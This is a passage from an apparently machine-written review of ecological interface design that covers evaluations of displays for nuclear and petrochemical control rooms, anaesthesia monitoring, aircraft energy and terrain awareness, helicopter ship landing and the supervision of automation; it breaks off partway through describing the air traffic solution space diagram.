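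The designers also added a predictor, which DURESS lacked. It uses a computer model of the drum's mass, energy and volume to forecast the level for the next three minutes, and a countdown appears if the forecast crosses a limit.

Anokhin and Ivkin, in *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity*, tested the display on the training simulator of the Leningrad plant with six licensed operators. Each operator did four exercises and three scenarios, the latter with a full crew, once with the conventional panels and once with the new display. Their main results were as follows:

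- Operators finished faster with the ecological display in about 80 percent of the 42 paired runs, often in half the time or less.
- They made their first response sooner in 92 percent.
- Errors triggered the plant's automatic protection twice with the ecological display and eight times with the conventional panels. Four of those eight were complete reactor shutdowns. The ecological display had none.

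These differences are large, but the trial's design makes them weaker evidence for ecological displays than they seem. Operators always did the exercises with the conventional panels first, so they had practised each problem before they saw it on the new screen. With the conventional panels they also had to walk between the control desk and instruments at the back of the room, and any screen that put the readings beside the controls would have saved that time. The three-minute forecast was another advantage, but a designer could add it to a conventional display. If the ten activations of the protection system were independent and equally likely with either display, a split at least as uneven as two against eight would occur by chance about 11 percent of the time.

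The display was also less self-explanatory than its designers had hoped. Operators who were shown a still picture of it without any explanation recognised 76 percent of its 22 elements. The horizontal direction means flow in the bars but time in the curves for past and predicted levels, and most operators had trouble with the curves because they took it to mean flow there too. This inconsistency breaks Vicente and Rasmussen's rule that a cue should always mean the same thing.

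The benefit was smaller in the scenarios, which began with the automatic controller in charge. The display did not directly show when the controller's commands no longer suited the water level, so operators waited until an imbalance proved that the controller had failed. Anokhin and Ivkin concluded that the display needed an element to show such a mismatch.

### Adding the task to the display

The sloping line had a more serious flaw. Suppose steam leaves a drum at 400 units while feedwater enters at 250. The line correctly shows that the operator eventually needs 150 more units of feedwater, but adding all 150 at once causes the drop and surge described above. The safe method is to increase the flow in steps. The forecast would show the danger, though an operator in a hurry might ignore it.

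Anokhin and Ivkin proposed adding a second slanting line, modelled on the director pointers in aircraft cockpits, to mark an interim target, such as 300 units. This pointer is task information because it shows how to get from one plant state to another, while the balance shows which states are acceptable. Designers could have derived the pointer from the constraints, since the shrinking bubbles also obey physical laws, but an operator with only a minute to act needs to know the target more than how it was derived.

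In *Integrating Task- and Work Domain-Based Work Analyses in Ecological Interface Design*, Jamieson, Miller and colleagues (2007) combined task and work domain information from the start. They applied several methods of work analysis to a petrochemical process, merged the resulting lists of what operators needed to know, and designed one interface to meet all of those needs. The interface therefore shows information that only the task analysis identifies, such as which step comes next, beside the balances.

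Abnormal events cost the petrochemical industry billions of dollars a year, so it has a strong financial reason to be interested in ecological interface design. Jamieson (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, tested the approach with professional operators, and one of the displays he compared added task information to the ecological one. In 2008 Lau and colleagues, including Jamieson himself, called this the most industrially representative study of an ecological interface and said it confirmed many of the laboratory findings. The Halden team still thought that combining ecological and task information needed more testing. They proposed adding explicit procedural support to ecological displays because their own displays had made so little difference when a procedure applied.

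With this combination, operators may follow the task information and stop looking at the constraints, much as Rasmussen's technicians fell back on their usual routine. A pointer that is usually right would encourage this habit. Designers can reduce this risk by drawing the suggestion on top of the constraint it is meant to satisfy, as Anokhin and Ivkin intended, so that an operator who follows the pointer also looks at the balance.

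### From the simulator to the control room

All these trials took place in simulators. Anokhin and Ivkin's four months of "trial operation" ran on the Leningrad plant's training simulator, and the later tests at Smolensk also used a simulator. Beltracchi's steam-cycle display, however, was installed and used in a real plant, the Experimental Breeder Reactor-II. In 2008 Lau and colleagues wrote that the nuclear industry had not yet widely adopted ecological design. For *Evaluating control room interface design and automation in petrochemical operations* (2015), Schwartz, Ikuma and Harvey visited petrochemical control rooms and found no system that helped operators make decisions. The screens showed data that operators had to put together themselves.

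One explanation is a shortage of convincing evidence. Lau and Jamieson wrote in *Ecological Interface Design for the Condenser Subsystems of a Boiling Water Reactor* that evidence from industrial settings was scarce when they began the work for the Halden trial. That trial and the Russian ones have added evidence, but it is still limited because they involved only six crews and six operators. A manager justifying a new control room would also want to know how the displays perform during start-up, shutdown and refuelling, which the Halden team left for later studies.

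The method is also hard to put into practice. In *Usability Evaluation of an Ecological Interface for Process Control Health Monitoring*, Upton, Doherty and O'Regan (2007) find its principles of visual design abstract and sometimes difficult to apply. A designer can finish a sound hierarchy and still not know what to draw. Standard control-room software offers pumps, valves and trend charts, but usually not graphics such as a bar that slides left when a flow turns negative. Anokhin and colleagues therefore had to write their own software, and custom software costs more to develop and validate.

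Designers have plenty of published guidance, but it does not lead them to ecological interface design. For process plants, Control Global's *Fitting the Workplace to the Worker* recommends ISO 11064, the international standard on control centres, and industry guidelines on alarms and control desks. For nuclear plants, the IAEA publishes *Human Factors Engineering in the Design of Nuclear Power Plants*. Lau and colleagues observe that conventional approaches, for which they cite the US regulator's review guidelines, usually consist of specific rules and lack an overall framework. A designer can check a label's size against a specific rule much more easily than they can check whether a set of constraints is complete.

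Most of the operators Anokhin and colleagues spoke to were very sceptical that an ecological display could replace the familiar piping diagrams. The most experienced were the most doubtful, although measurements showed that they too handled complex situations better with the new display. They may have doubted it partly because they stood to lose the advantage that years of practice with the old panels gave them over newcomers. Anokhin and colleagues also noticed that the word "ecological" makes non-specialists wary, and that many researchers now speak of advanced or high-performance displays instead.

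A plant could keep its old screens and add an ecological one beside them. Lau and colleagues say that such mixtures are typical of industry practice. Anokhin and colleagues warn that operators might make mistakes because they would have to keep switching between two ways of reading the plant. The Halden crews worked with such a mixture and showed no marked loss in any condition, which is mildly reassuring. But they used it under observation for two days, too briefly to form habits with the new screens that could conflict with the old ones.

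## Displays for anaesthesia and patient monitoring

Anaesthetists also do supervisory control. Drugs keep the patient unconscious, a ventilator often does the breathing, and the anaesthetist watches the patient and steps in when something goes wrong. The monitor beside the operating table is much like an old control panel. *Evaluations of physiological monitoring displays* (Görges and Staggers, 2008) reports that the monitor shows each sensor's data as a separate number or waveform, so clinicians must combine them in their heads.

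### Why a patient is harder to analyse than a plant

Engineers design industrial plants, but physiologists have to discover the body's constraints by studying it. Sanderson (2006), in *The multimodal world of medical monitoring displays*, points out that physiologists don't know enough to model physiology in general, let alone in one individual. Clinicians also have few sensors, so a display has to calculate many of the higher-level variables.

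Patients differ from one another more than industrial plants of the same design do. A blood pressure that suits a healthy twenty-year-old may be too low for an older person whose body has adapted to years of high pressure, so a designer cannot mark one normal value for everybody.

The body also has its own automatic controllers. When a person bleeds, reflexes narrow the blood vessels and speed up the heart, which keeps blood pressure up and hides the loss. Analysts can argue about whether a model of a plant should include its controllers, but in a patient the heart and vessels are both the process and part of its control. Sanderson finds that the standard form of work domain analysis does not easily capture these control loops. Miller proposed a different framework for intensive care, based partly on how the body regulates itself, and early tests of displays built on it were promising.

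### Pressure, flow and resistance

Hajdukiewicz and colleagues published a work domain analysis of anaesthesia in 2001. The hierarchy below is a much shorter illustration that covers only the circulation.

| Level | In the circulation |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | The brain, heart and other organs get enough oxygen |
| Abstract function | Balances of oxygen and blood volume; the pressure that drives the flow |
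| Generalized function | Pumping blood, distributing it and returning it to the heart |
| Physical function | Strength and rate of the heartbeat; width of the vessels |
| Physical form | Location, size and damage of the heart and vessels |

One relation at the abstract function level is

*P* = *F* × *R*

where *P* is the difference in pressure between the arteries and the large veins near the heart, *F* is the amount of blood the heart pumps each minute, and *R* is the resistance of the vessels. These invented figures show why a clinician needs more than the pressure:

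| Patient | *P* (mmHg) | *F* (litres a minute) | *R* (mmHg per litre a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual state | 90 | 5 | 18 |
| Bleeding, vessels narrowed | 90 | 3 | 30 |
| Bleeding heavily, vessels narrowed | 60 | 2 | 30 |
| Severe infection, vessels widened | 60 | 7.5 | 8 |

A clinician who saw only the pressure would think the second patient was normal and could not tell the last two apart. But the third patient needs blood or fluid, while the fourth may need a drug that narrows the vessels. A clinician who also knows the fourth patient's flow can divide 60 by 7.5, get a resistance of 8 and see that the vessels have widened. A failing heart can produce the same figures as heavy bleeding. The pressure in the veins helps to distinguish them, because it is usually low after bleeding and high when the heart cannot pump the blood onward.

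No instrument measures resistance directly, so a display has to calculate it from the other two quantities. The equation then always balances, as it does with a calculated outflow in DURESS, so it cannot be used to detect a faulty sensor. The display can only show which part of the circulation seems to have changed.

Even blood flow is often not measured. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* (Andrade, Quinlan and colleagues, 2020) describes a display that needed a pulmonary artery catheter to obtain flow and resistance. Most anaesthetists do not use this catheter routinely, so the designers later made a version without those values.

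### Two pictures of the circulation

Effken and colleagues (1997) compared a strip chart, which plotted pressures and flow separately, with two graphics. One showed how the parts of the circulation connect, and the other showed what was causing the pressures and flow to change. The simulated patient had a weak heart, high resistance or too little fluid, and participants corrected the problem with simulated drugs. Görges and Staggers summarise three experiments.

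In the first experiment, 18 psychology students each used one display. All three groups started treatment equally quickly, but the students whose display showed the causes used fewer drugs and kept the patient within the target range for longer. In the second, 11 psychology students used all three displays. They started treatment sooner with either graphic than with the strip chart, and again used the fewest drugs when the display showed the causes.

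The third experiment tested six experienced critical care nurses and six nursing students. Both groups started treatment sooner with the graphics, and both kept the patient in range longest with the display of causes. With the simpler graphic, the students kept the patient in range as long as the nurses did.

The number of drugs is a useful measure because someone who doesn't know why the pressure is low has to try one remedy after another. These results suggest that displaying the causes helped people diagnose the problem. However, each simulated drug changed only one property of the circulation. Real drugs are seldom that selective, so a graphic with one element for each cause suited this simulation better than it would suit a real patient.

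### Faster answers and wrong answers

George Blike and his colleagues designed a display to help anaesthetists recognise and find the cause of shock, in which the circulation fails to supply the organs. They first interviewed cardiac anaesthetists to learn how experts make this diagnosis. The display had two shapes that changed with the readings, and gauges whose arrows pointed to 12 o'clock when a value was normal.

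In a 1999 experiment, 11 anaesthetists judged ten cases, five with shock and five without, from still screens. They made fewer diagnostic errors with the new display than with plain numbers, and were faster at recognising the absence of shock and at finding its cause when it was present. But they had all used the numbers first, on the same cases, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

A second experiment in 2000, with seven anaesthetists, added a version without the shapes. Participants found the cause of shock faster with the full display, but they were less accurate at recognising whether the patient was in shock. They made the fewest errors about the cause with the version without shapes. Participants used that version in both sessions and improved with practice, which gave it an advantage, but the result gives little support to the idea that the shapes themselves helped. In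 an earlier study by Cole and Stewart, eight respiratory therapists took half as long to judge a patient's breathing from a graphic as from a table, with similar error rates.

Zhang and colleagues then tested Blike's display on 12 anaesthetists with a simulated patient whose condition changed over time. The display was meant for circulatory problems, but it did not help anaesthetists recognise them sooner. It helped only with bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways. In three of the four scenarios, participants were more aware of individual readings with the ordinary monitor. They understood the patient's condition better with the new display in one scenario, blood loss. Sanderson suggests that the display may have done poorly because it had no digits and no record of recent values.

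In a 1999 study by Jungk and colleagues, 20 anaesthetists moved sliders to bring a patient's readings back to normal. They failed in 37 percent of tasks with an ordinary trend display and in 13 percent with an ecological one, although they worked faster with the trend display. In a 2000 study, the team added an ecological display to a simulator's monitor. Three of the eight anaesthetists who used it missed a serious loss of blood, while none of those with the ordinary monitor missed it. The anaesthetists with the new display had looked at it for 43 percent of the operation.

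After a redesign, all eight participants in a second experiment noticed the bleeding, though one missed a leak around the breathing tube. They had taken part in the first experiment, so they had faced both problems before. The first result still matters because a display that holds a person's attention can make an emergency harder to notice.

A display may also include the right variable but show it in a way that clinicians miss. *Evaluation of a graphical cardiovascular display in a high fidelity simulator* (Drews, Agutter and colleagues, 2003) describes a display that draws the circulation as a pipe whose segments grow and shrink with the pressures. Andrade and colleagues report that ten anaesthetists with this picture detected and treated a shortage of blood to the heart muscle faster than ten with numbers, but the picture group was no faster at detecting a severe allergic reaction. A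 change in vascular resistance should have alerted them to the reaction, but they did not notice that part of the drawing. The designers later made it more prominent.

### Which displays count as ecological

Sanderson treats work domain analysis as a defining requirement of ecological interface design and calls displays made without it configural graphics. By that standard, most of the displays in this section only look like ecological interfaces. Effken's team came closer than most because they set out to show both the anatomy and the causal relations of the circulation, but they worked from published guidelines for graphics rather than from a work domain analysis. Blike's team modelled how experts diagnose shock, which is closer to control task analysis, the second phase of cognitive work analysis, than to work domain analysis, the first.

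Such displays can still contain the right information. Sanderson notes that Zhang's later display shares some content with the analysis by Hajdukiewicz and colleagues. But a designer who starts with one diagnosis, such as shock, has no systematic way to find out what else the display should show. That may be one reason the benefits varied so much between emergencies. Sanderson expects work domain analysis to make them more predictable.

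It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires a new graphical display. Tappan and colleagues left an ordinary monitor almost unchanged and added beside each reading a triangle that grew as a change became more likely. With the triangles, the 22 participants noticed changes about 14 seconds sooner and missed 11 percent of them instead of 19 percent. The triangles do not explain a change, but for detection alone they may be a simpler solution than an ecological display.

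### Listening while looking elsewhere

An anaesthetist who is bent over the patient placing a breathing tube cannot use a visual display. A screen keeps information in view, but people have to turn towards it to see it. They can hear a sound wherever they are looking, although it fades at once and everyone else in the room has to hear it too.

The pulse oximeter, already used successfully in operating theatres, measures the oxygen in the blood through the skin. It beeps with each heartbeat and lowers the pitch as the oxygen level falls. Craven and McIndoe found that clinicians noticed a fall sooner when the pitch changed than when it was fixed. Clinicians are less good at judging exact levels. Morris and Mohacsi found that anaesthetists overestimated the oxygen level and underestimated how far it had changed.

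Marcus Watson and Penelope Sanderson designed a similar sound for breathing, which conveyed the breathing rate, the volume of each breath and the carbon dioxide level at the end of each breath. In the last of three experiments, published in 2004, 11 anaesthetists and 10 information technology postgraduates monitored simulated patients while doing arithmetic, which the researchers had told them was the main task. The participants used the sound alone, a screen alone or both.

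The anaesthetists judged whether readings were abnormal about equally well with sound, a screen, or both. The postgraduates judged the patient best with both and worst with sound alone, so training probably matters. However, 11 anaesthetists are too few to prove that sound works as well as a screen. Participants did better at the arithmetic when they monitored by sound alone. Seagull and colleagues similarly found that people did better at a second task with sound, although they detected problems faster with a screen.

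Clinicians try to keep a newborn's oxygen level within a target range, because too much oxygen is harmful as well as too little. They can hear from a falling pitch that the level is dropping, but not whether it has left the range. *Novel Pulse Oximetry Sonifications for Neonatal Oxygen Saturation Monitoring* (2016) concludes from a laboratory study that adding a reference sound may help clinicians hear when a baby's oxygen leaves the range, and by how much. This could be especially useful when staff move a baby between wards.

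Designers need more than the original method to choose between sound and vision, because a hierarchy shows what a clinician may need to know but not where the clinician will be looking at the time. Sanderson therefore wants designers to also use the other phases of cognitive work analysis, and to study when clinicians need to pay attention as well as what information they need.

### From simulated patients to real ones

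Görges and Staggers found faster responses or decisions in 18 of 31 studies, and better accuracy in 13 of the 19 that measured it. Andrade and colleagues found faster responses in 12 of 16 studies and better accuracy or treatment in 10. But the two reviews share many experiments, so the second does little to confirm the first. The studies were also small. Where researchers gave each group a different display, groups averaged fewer than eight people.

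Some comparisons favoured the new display for reasons unrelated to its graphics. In a study by Michels and colleagues, anaesthetists with the new display saw everything on one screen, while the others had to switch among four. Clinicians' preferences are also an unreliable guide to which display works better. Law and colleagues tested 40 staff from a neonatal intensive care unit, who preferred graphs of a baby's recent readings but chose better actions after reading a written summary. In a later study, new displays helped 16 intensive care nurses decide faster and more accurately which of two patients to treat first, yet nine of the nurses preferred the conventional equipment. Sharp and Helmicki applied ecological design to neonatal intensive care in 1998, but Görges and Staggers do not include their work.

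Kamaleswaran and McGregor (2016), in *A Review of Visual Representations of Physiologic Data*, list 39 papers. Nine used live data from real patients. These were evaluations or descriptions of working systems, and the review classes none as an experiment. In one of the nine, Wachter and colleagues put a graphic of the lungs in an intensive care unit for 11 days. Doctors looked at it about six times a visit and nurses about once, and staff rated it slightly above the middle of the scale. This shows that staff will use such a display, but the researchers did not measure whether patients did better.

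A few designs reached the market. By 2008, according to Görges and Staggers, a Dräger anaesthesia workstation included a version of Blike's display. General Electric sold a display that predicts the concentration of anaesthetic drugs in the body. In a simulator, anaesthetists using that display kept heart rate and blood pressure steadier and woke the patient two minutes sooner. The display provides information that sensors don't, but it relies on a model of how drugs spread through the body, which may not fit a particular patient.

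Another product that failed was a polygon display on a commercial anaesthesia machine. In an experiment with 13 trainee anaesthetists, it had led to faster and more accurate detection than numbers, but so few customers used it that the manufacturer dropped it. Drews and Westenskow blamed reluctance to change and the polygon's scaling, which could make a dangerous change in one reading less visible than a similar change in another. In *The right picture is worth a thousand numbers*, they also say that a lack of conclusive clinical evidence had delayed the use of graphical displays in general.

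Better information does not always improve patients' health. In 1998, Cunningham and colleagues found that a computer display of trends in an Edinburgh neonatal unit did not by itself reduce illness or deaths, although staff generally liked it. The display was not an ecological one, but ecological displays would also need to be tested for their effect on patients' health.

A trial to test whether a display reduces serious complications would have to be very large. If 2 percent of patients suffer a serious complication and a display reduces this to 1.5 percent, researchers would need about 10,800 patients in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could measure how long real patients spend outside a safe range of blood pressure or oxygen. This would show whether the gains from the simulator carry over to an operating theatre, though not whether more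 patients survive.

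## Energy and terrain displays for pilots

Engineers can model an aircraft far more completely than a patient, because its height and speed obey well-understood mechanics. But pilots cannot control height and speed independently. The throttle sets the engines' thrust, and the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail, raises or lowers the nose. Each changes both height and speed, which the instruments show as separate readings. *Theoretical Foundations for a Total Energy-Based Perspective Flight-Path Display* (Amelink, Mulder and colleagues, 2005) calls this coupling one of the most difficult aspects of flying by hand. It matters most near the ground. According to *Investigation of Energy Management during Approach* (van den Hoven, de Jong and colleagues), most accidents happen during approach and landing, and in many of them the aircraft has too much or too little energy.

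### Height and speed as one quantity

An aircraft has energy because of its height and because of its speed. Dividing the sum by the aircraft's weight gives its specific energy, which engineers measure in metres:

*h*E = *h* + *V*²/2*g*

where *h* is height, *V* is speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. This is the height the aircraft would reach if it turned all its speed into height. At 3,000 metres and 200 metres a second, the total is 3,000 + 2,039, or about 5,039 metres. Suppose the pilot raises the nose and lets the aircraft slow to 150 metres a second while thrust exactly balances drag. The total stays the same, the speed part shrinks to 1,147 metres, and the aircraft gains about 892 metres of height.

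The total changes when thrust and drag differ. For small climb angles,

(*T* − *D*)/*W* = *γ* + (d*V*/d*t*)/*g*

where *T* is thrust, *D* is drag, *W* is weight and *γ* is the climb angle in radians. If the left side is 0.05, the aircraft can climb at about 3 degrees without losing speed, or fly level and gain about half a metre a second every second, or do some of each. The throttle sets the left side, and the elevator decides how to divide it. This is an approximation, because a sharp pull on the elevator also adds drag.

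Height and speed describe the aircraft's state completely, and so do its potential and kinetic energy. Limits on height and speed depend on each other in complicated ways, whereas the two energies add up, and each control has one main effect on them. Van Paassen and colleagues recommend trying several such descriptions during a work domain analysis, because the variables an analyst picks affect which functions the analyst notices.

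### A track beside the tunnel

Amelink and colleagues used an abstraction hierarchy to link the throttle and elevator, through energy, to the pilot's goals for height and speed. They then added energy to a tunnel-in-the-sky display, which draws the planned route as a row of frames for the pilot to fly through. The tunnel shows the right height, and a track beside it shows the right total energy. An aircraft above the track has too much energy, and one below it has too little.

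In this invented example, the pilot should be at 1,000 metres and 80 metres a second:

| Height | Speed | Total energy | Position on the display | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 80 m/s | 1,326 m | In the tunnel, on the track | None |
| 950 m | 86 m/s | 1,327 m | Below the tunnel, on the track | Raise the nose |
| 950 m | 74 m/s | 1,229 m | Below the tunnel, further below the track | Add thrust |
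| 1,000 m | 86 m/s | 1,377 m | In the tunnel, above the track | Reduce thrust |

The altimeter reads the same in the second and third rows, but adding thrust in the second would leave the aircraft with too much energy.

The display also has two moving symbols. The flight-path symbol shows where the aircraft is heading, and a line called the total energy angle shows the left side of the equation above. When the line is above the flight-path symbol, the aircraft is speeding up. Pilots can also see ahead of time that they will need to change their path at constant speed if the track and tunnel bend together, or change speed if the track moves away from the tunnel.

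The underlying balance resembles the one in DURESS, where a separate graphic shows the energy in each reservoir. Van Paassen and colleagues say the aircraft display looks so different because existing instruments already fill the panel and because pilots need to relate energy to their path through the air as they see it from the cockpit. Van Paassen and colleagues prefer to add to the standard instruments because pilots train on them and authorities have certified them. Vicente had hoped that ecological design would let designers start afresh.

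### Seven pilots on approach

Amelink tried the display with two pilots, too few to test whether it helped. But they revealed a problem by steering the flight-path symbol along the energy track and the energy line along the tunnel, instead of the reverse. Van den Hoven and colleagues gave the energy line and track the same colour to show that they belonged together. They also corrected the track's shape, which had not accounted for the squared speed in the formula.

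They then tested the revised display with seven professional pilots in a simulated Cessna Citation. The comparison display had the same tunnel, with markers for the target speed instead of energy information. Each pilot flew six approaches with each display, after at least six practice runs.

With the energy display, the pilots kept closer to the target energy but reported a higher workload. They also held their speed more accurately on smooth, continuous descents, but not on stepped descents, where they had to slow down faster and had less time to interpret the display. Four pilots preferred the comparison display, two preferred the energy display and one was neutral.

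The matching colours did not end the confusion. The track looked like a path, so pilots sometimes steered towards it when it meant they should change speed, which could make the error worse. Some also missed the times for lowering the flaps and landing gear because they were watching the track. But almost all the pilots liked seeing the energy line respond at once to the throttle.

This is a mixed result for a display meant to make energy easy to perceive. More practice might reduce the workload, as the pilots expected. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the energy display, because van den Hoven and colleagues had removed its target speed markers. The pilots' answers suggested that a combination of the two displays would suit them better. One participant suggested letting the autopilot fly the approach and using the display to monitor it, so the display may be more useful to a pilot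 who is supervising than to one who is flying, though the trial did not test this.

Van den Hoven and colleagues also calculated how much of an aircraft's ability to lose energy each approach would use. If drag exceeds idle thrust by 10 percent of the aircraft's weight, a 3-degree descent at constant speed uses about 52 percent of that ability. Slowing by 0.5 metres per second each second during the descent raises the figure to 103 percent, so the pilot must lower the flaps or landing gear to add drag. The energy display shows how far the aircraft is from its target, but it does not show this limit. In *Using Ecological Interface Design for Energy Management During Idle-Thrust Approaches*, Van Paassen, Gernaey and colleagues (2007) designed displays for two idle-thrust procedures. Pilots could plan and fly the approach with both displays.

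### Seconds, minutes and hours

A plant operator can often take time to find the cause of a fault. Pilots in flight, according to van Paassen and colleagues, usually reconfigure the aircraft, manage what still works, look for a place to land, and leave further diagnosis to mechanics. Pilots' displays therefore need to show what the aircraft can still do more than why something broke.

Timing also matters more in flight than in DURESS. A pilot who turns away from a mountain slowly may hit it, while a DURESS operator who adjusts a valve slowly delays the plant in reaching its goals. A display cannot show the result of every possible turn at every moment, so designers assume a standard manoeuvre, such as a turn banked at 25 to 30 degrees, and draw its result.

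Pilots also plan over different spans of time at once. They control the aircraft's attitude over seconds, its path over minutes and the whole flight over hours. A display for avoiding terrain has to account for the few seconds an aircraft takes to begin climbing, while a display for planning a whole route can ignore them. Van Paassen and colleagues say that designers have generally built displays for one span of time, and that nobody has yet integrated them all.

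Turbulence also makes it harder to apply one of Vicente and Rasmussen's principles, that people should act directly on the display. A pilot in a shaking cockpit can hold a stick much more reliably than they can drag a symbol across a screen.

### Seeing whether the aircraft can climb over a mountain

A synthetic vision display draws the terrain ahead from a database, so pilots can see mountains through cloud, but it does not show whether the aircraft can climb over them. Borst and his colleagues at Delft set out to add this information, starting with a work domain analysis. *EID for a Terrain-Aware Synthetic Vision System* (Borst, Suijkerbuijk and colleagues, 2005) presents the preliminary results of that analysis.

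In the finished display that van Paassen and colleagues describe, one line across the terrain marks the steepest straight climb the aircraft can sustain, and another marks the steepest climb in a turn. Other symbols show the current energy rate and the best climb speed, and a box allows for the time needed to pull up.

Suppose a ridge rises 600 metres above the aircraft, 8 kilometres ahead. On the screen, its top appears 4.3 degrees above the horizon. If the aircraft can sustain a climb of 5 degrees, the climb line lies above the ridge, and the aircraft would clear it by about 100 metres. But pulling up takes time. If the aircraft flies level for 5 seconds at 80 metres a second before climbing, the clearance shrinks to about 65 metres. If an engine fails and the steepest climb drops to 3 degrees, the line falls below the ridge. The pilot can then see that climbing straight ahead will not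 work, even if no procedure covers an engine failure at that spot.

Borst, Mulder and van Paassen (2009) found in an experiment that these additions improved pilots' situation awareness and their decisions in unanticipated events, compared with a display that told them what to do. The comparison matters because existing terrain avoidance systems give commands without showing the reasons behind them.

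### Flying closer to visible limits

A pilot who can see exactly where the limit lies may be tempted to fly close to it. Rasmussen had warned in 1997 that people's activities tend to migrate towards the boundary of safe performance. Comans (2017), in *Visualizing Rules, Regulations, and Procedures in Ecological Information Systems*, reports that this happened when Borst and colleagues tested their terrain display for *Design and Simulator Evaluation of an Ecological Synthetic Vision Display* (2010). It also happened with a side-view display that Rijneveld, Borst and colleagues designed to show the limits set by terrain and other traffic. In both experiments, some pilots flew considerably closer to the terrain with the ecological display. (A word seems to be missing from the sentence in which Comans says this, but he gives it as an example of limit seeking.)

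A 50-foot margin over a ridge avoids a collision just as a 2,000-foot margin does, but a pilot who counts on 50 feet will hit the ridge if the terrain database puts its top 60 feet too low. Temptation may be only one cause of such small margins. Comans notes that distances and heights are hard to judge on the perspective display, so pilots could have seen that they would clear the terrain without knowing by how much.

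He proposed drawing the terrain and the required safety margin so that pilots can tell them apart. The terrain is a physical limit, whereas a rule to stay 500 feet above it is an intentional one, which a pilot may break in an emergency. If the only escape route clears a ridge by 300 feet, a display that merges the margin with the terrain would show no way out. The side-view display partly had this flaw. It drew the safety zone around another aircraft as a solid shape, although the zone exists only by rule, but marked the minimum height over terrain with a line.

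Comans tested both revised displays:

| | Perspective display | Side-view display |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 commercial pilots | 8 experienced pilots and 8 students |
| Comparison | Each person used both versions | Each group used one version |
| Conflicts | Terrain | Terrain and traffic together |
| Clearance over terrain with the margin drawn | Greater | No clear gain |

In the first experiment, pilots in easy situations flew just above the margin to save fuel and avoid long detours. In harder ones, they used the margin to decide which way to turn and when to stop. They still sought a limit, but a safer one. In the second experiment, flight paths varied less with the revised display, which suggests that people flew more precisely. Comans attributes the lack of a clear safety gain to too little training, unsuitable scenarios and too few participants. Those explanations are plausible,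 but he offered them after seeing the results. The evidence for drawing margins therefore comes mainly from one experiment, and he calls for more validation.

Comans had people fly by hand, without automation, in exceptional situations. His experiments do not show whether pilots would drift towards a visible limit over years of ordinary flights, when they have fuel to save and nothing goes wrong.

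### Landing on a moving ship

A display can also be based on a cue that people use naturally. For example, a driver can use the growing image of an obstacle to judge the time left before a collision at the current speed, which researchers call *τ*. The display in *Ecological design of augmentation improves helicopter ship landing maneuvers* (Morice, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, 2021) shows how fast *τ* is changing.

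If *x* is the distance to the deck, *V* the closing speed and *a* a steady deceleration, then *τ* = *x*/*V* and

d*τ*/d*t* = −1 + *ax*/*V*²

To stop exactly at the deck, the helicopter needs *a* = *V*²/2*x*, which makes the rate −0.5. At 40 metres and 8 metres a second, for example, *τ* is 5 seconds and the right deceleration is 0.8 metres a second every second. One second later, *τ* is 4.5. A rate nearer to −1 means the helicopter will hit the deck too hard, and a rate nearer to zero means it will stop short. (Morice and colleagues describe these two errors the other way round, which does not fit the equation.)

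Sixteen people who had never flown landed a simplified helicopter in a simulator. The helicopter followed a fixed path, so they controlled only its speed. The cockpit hid the deck for the last 27 percent of the approach. They flew with no aid, with a picture that replaced the hidden deck, or with a gauge that compared the current rate with −0.5.

In rough seas, the gauge shortened the average landing phase from 27.9 seconds to 23.6. This evidence is weak, because the main analysis found no significant effect of the aids on landing time. The difference was significant only in a one-sided follow-up test, and would have missed the usual threshold in a two-sided test. The gauge reduced the hardest braking, and participants' control movements followed the rate more closely. But neither aid significantly softened the impact, which was one of the participants' two goals.

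Participants preferred the picture of the deck and rated the work easier with it than with the gauge. Morice and colleagues suggest that people normally pick up *τ* without thinking, whereas they had to read the gauge consciously. If so, the gauge turned a perceptual task into a reading task, the opposite of the aim of ecological design. The gauge also leaves out the helicopter's own limits. A heavily loaded helicopter may lack the power to slow down as the gauge indicates, and Morice and colleagues say a realistic version would have to show pilots whether the engine has enough power.

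## Designing displays for supervising automated controllers and vehicles

Most of the pilots in the Delft terrain experiments flew by hand. When a computer does the flying or driving, the supervisor has to judge the computer as well as the situation. Adaptive cruise control, for example, brakes and accelerates a car to keep a set gap from the car ahead. The driver needs to know how fast the gap is closing and whether the system can brake hard enough. Designers therefore have to decide how much of the automation to include in the model behind the display.

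### Where the automation goes in the model

One option is to leave the automation out of the work domain analysis. *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, a thesis from Delft, treats the automation as separate from the work domain and gives the person and the computer the same representation of the domain's constraints. An air traffic display by Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues follows a similar principle. Its hierarchy covers the aircraft, their possible speeds and the distance they must keep from one another, but not the computer that advises the controller. A controller can check any advice against these constraints without knowing how the computer arrived at it. However, the display does not show what kinds of traffic the computer handles badly.

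A designer can instead describe the automation's own functions and limits. *On the representation of automation using a work domain analysis* uses an abstraction hierarchy to model a camera and its automated components as separate systems, which Naikar's reading of work domain analysis allows. The model shows which components the automation uses and what purposes they serve, which helps a photographer judge whether the automation suits the scene. For example, a photographer who knows that many autofocus systems need contrast will focus by hand on a blank wall.

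The same paper also maps the camera's use on a decision ladder, a template of the steps from noticing something to acting on it. The ladder shows how the user's actions alternate with the automation's, which helps a supervisor judge which of them has to act next. The paper concludes that users also need the information in the hierarchy, which an analyst who drew only the ladder would normally miss.

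*Conceptualization of Human Factors in Automated Driving by Work Domain Analysis* (2020) explains that the driver relies on the automation to drive, while even a highly automated car relies on the driver in conditions it can't handle. Lintern and Zhang object that companies have put automated driving systems on public roads with little evidence that they improve safety or productivity. They also find that research on drivers and automation has relied on single accidents and on observing people drive. They used work domain analysis to build a more systematic model.

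### The solution space diagram

An air traffic controller has to keep aircraft apart without sending them on long detours. Each aircraft has a protected zone with a radius of 5 nautical miles, which no other aircraft at a similar height may enter. A radar screen shows where the aircraft are, but the controller has to work out which ones will come too close to each other. The solution space diagram, which Borst and his colleagues at Delft developed, shows which speeds and headings would cause a conflict.

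Suppose the controller selects aircraft A, and aircraft B is nearby at the same height. The computer builds the diagram in five steps:

1. It draws a circle with a radius of 5 miles around B.
2. It draws two lines from A that just touch the circle. If A moves relative to B in any direction between these lines, it will enter B's protected zone. Each line makes an angle of arcsin(5/*d*) with the direct line to B, where *d* is the distance between the aircraft in nautical miles.
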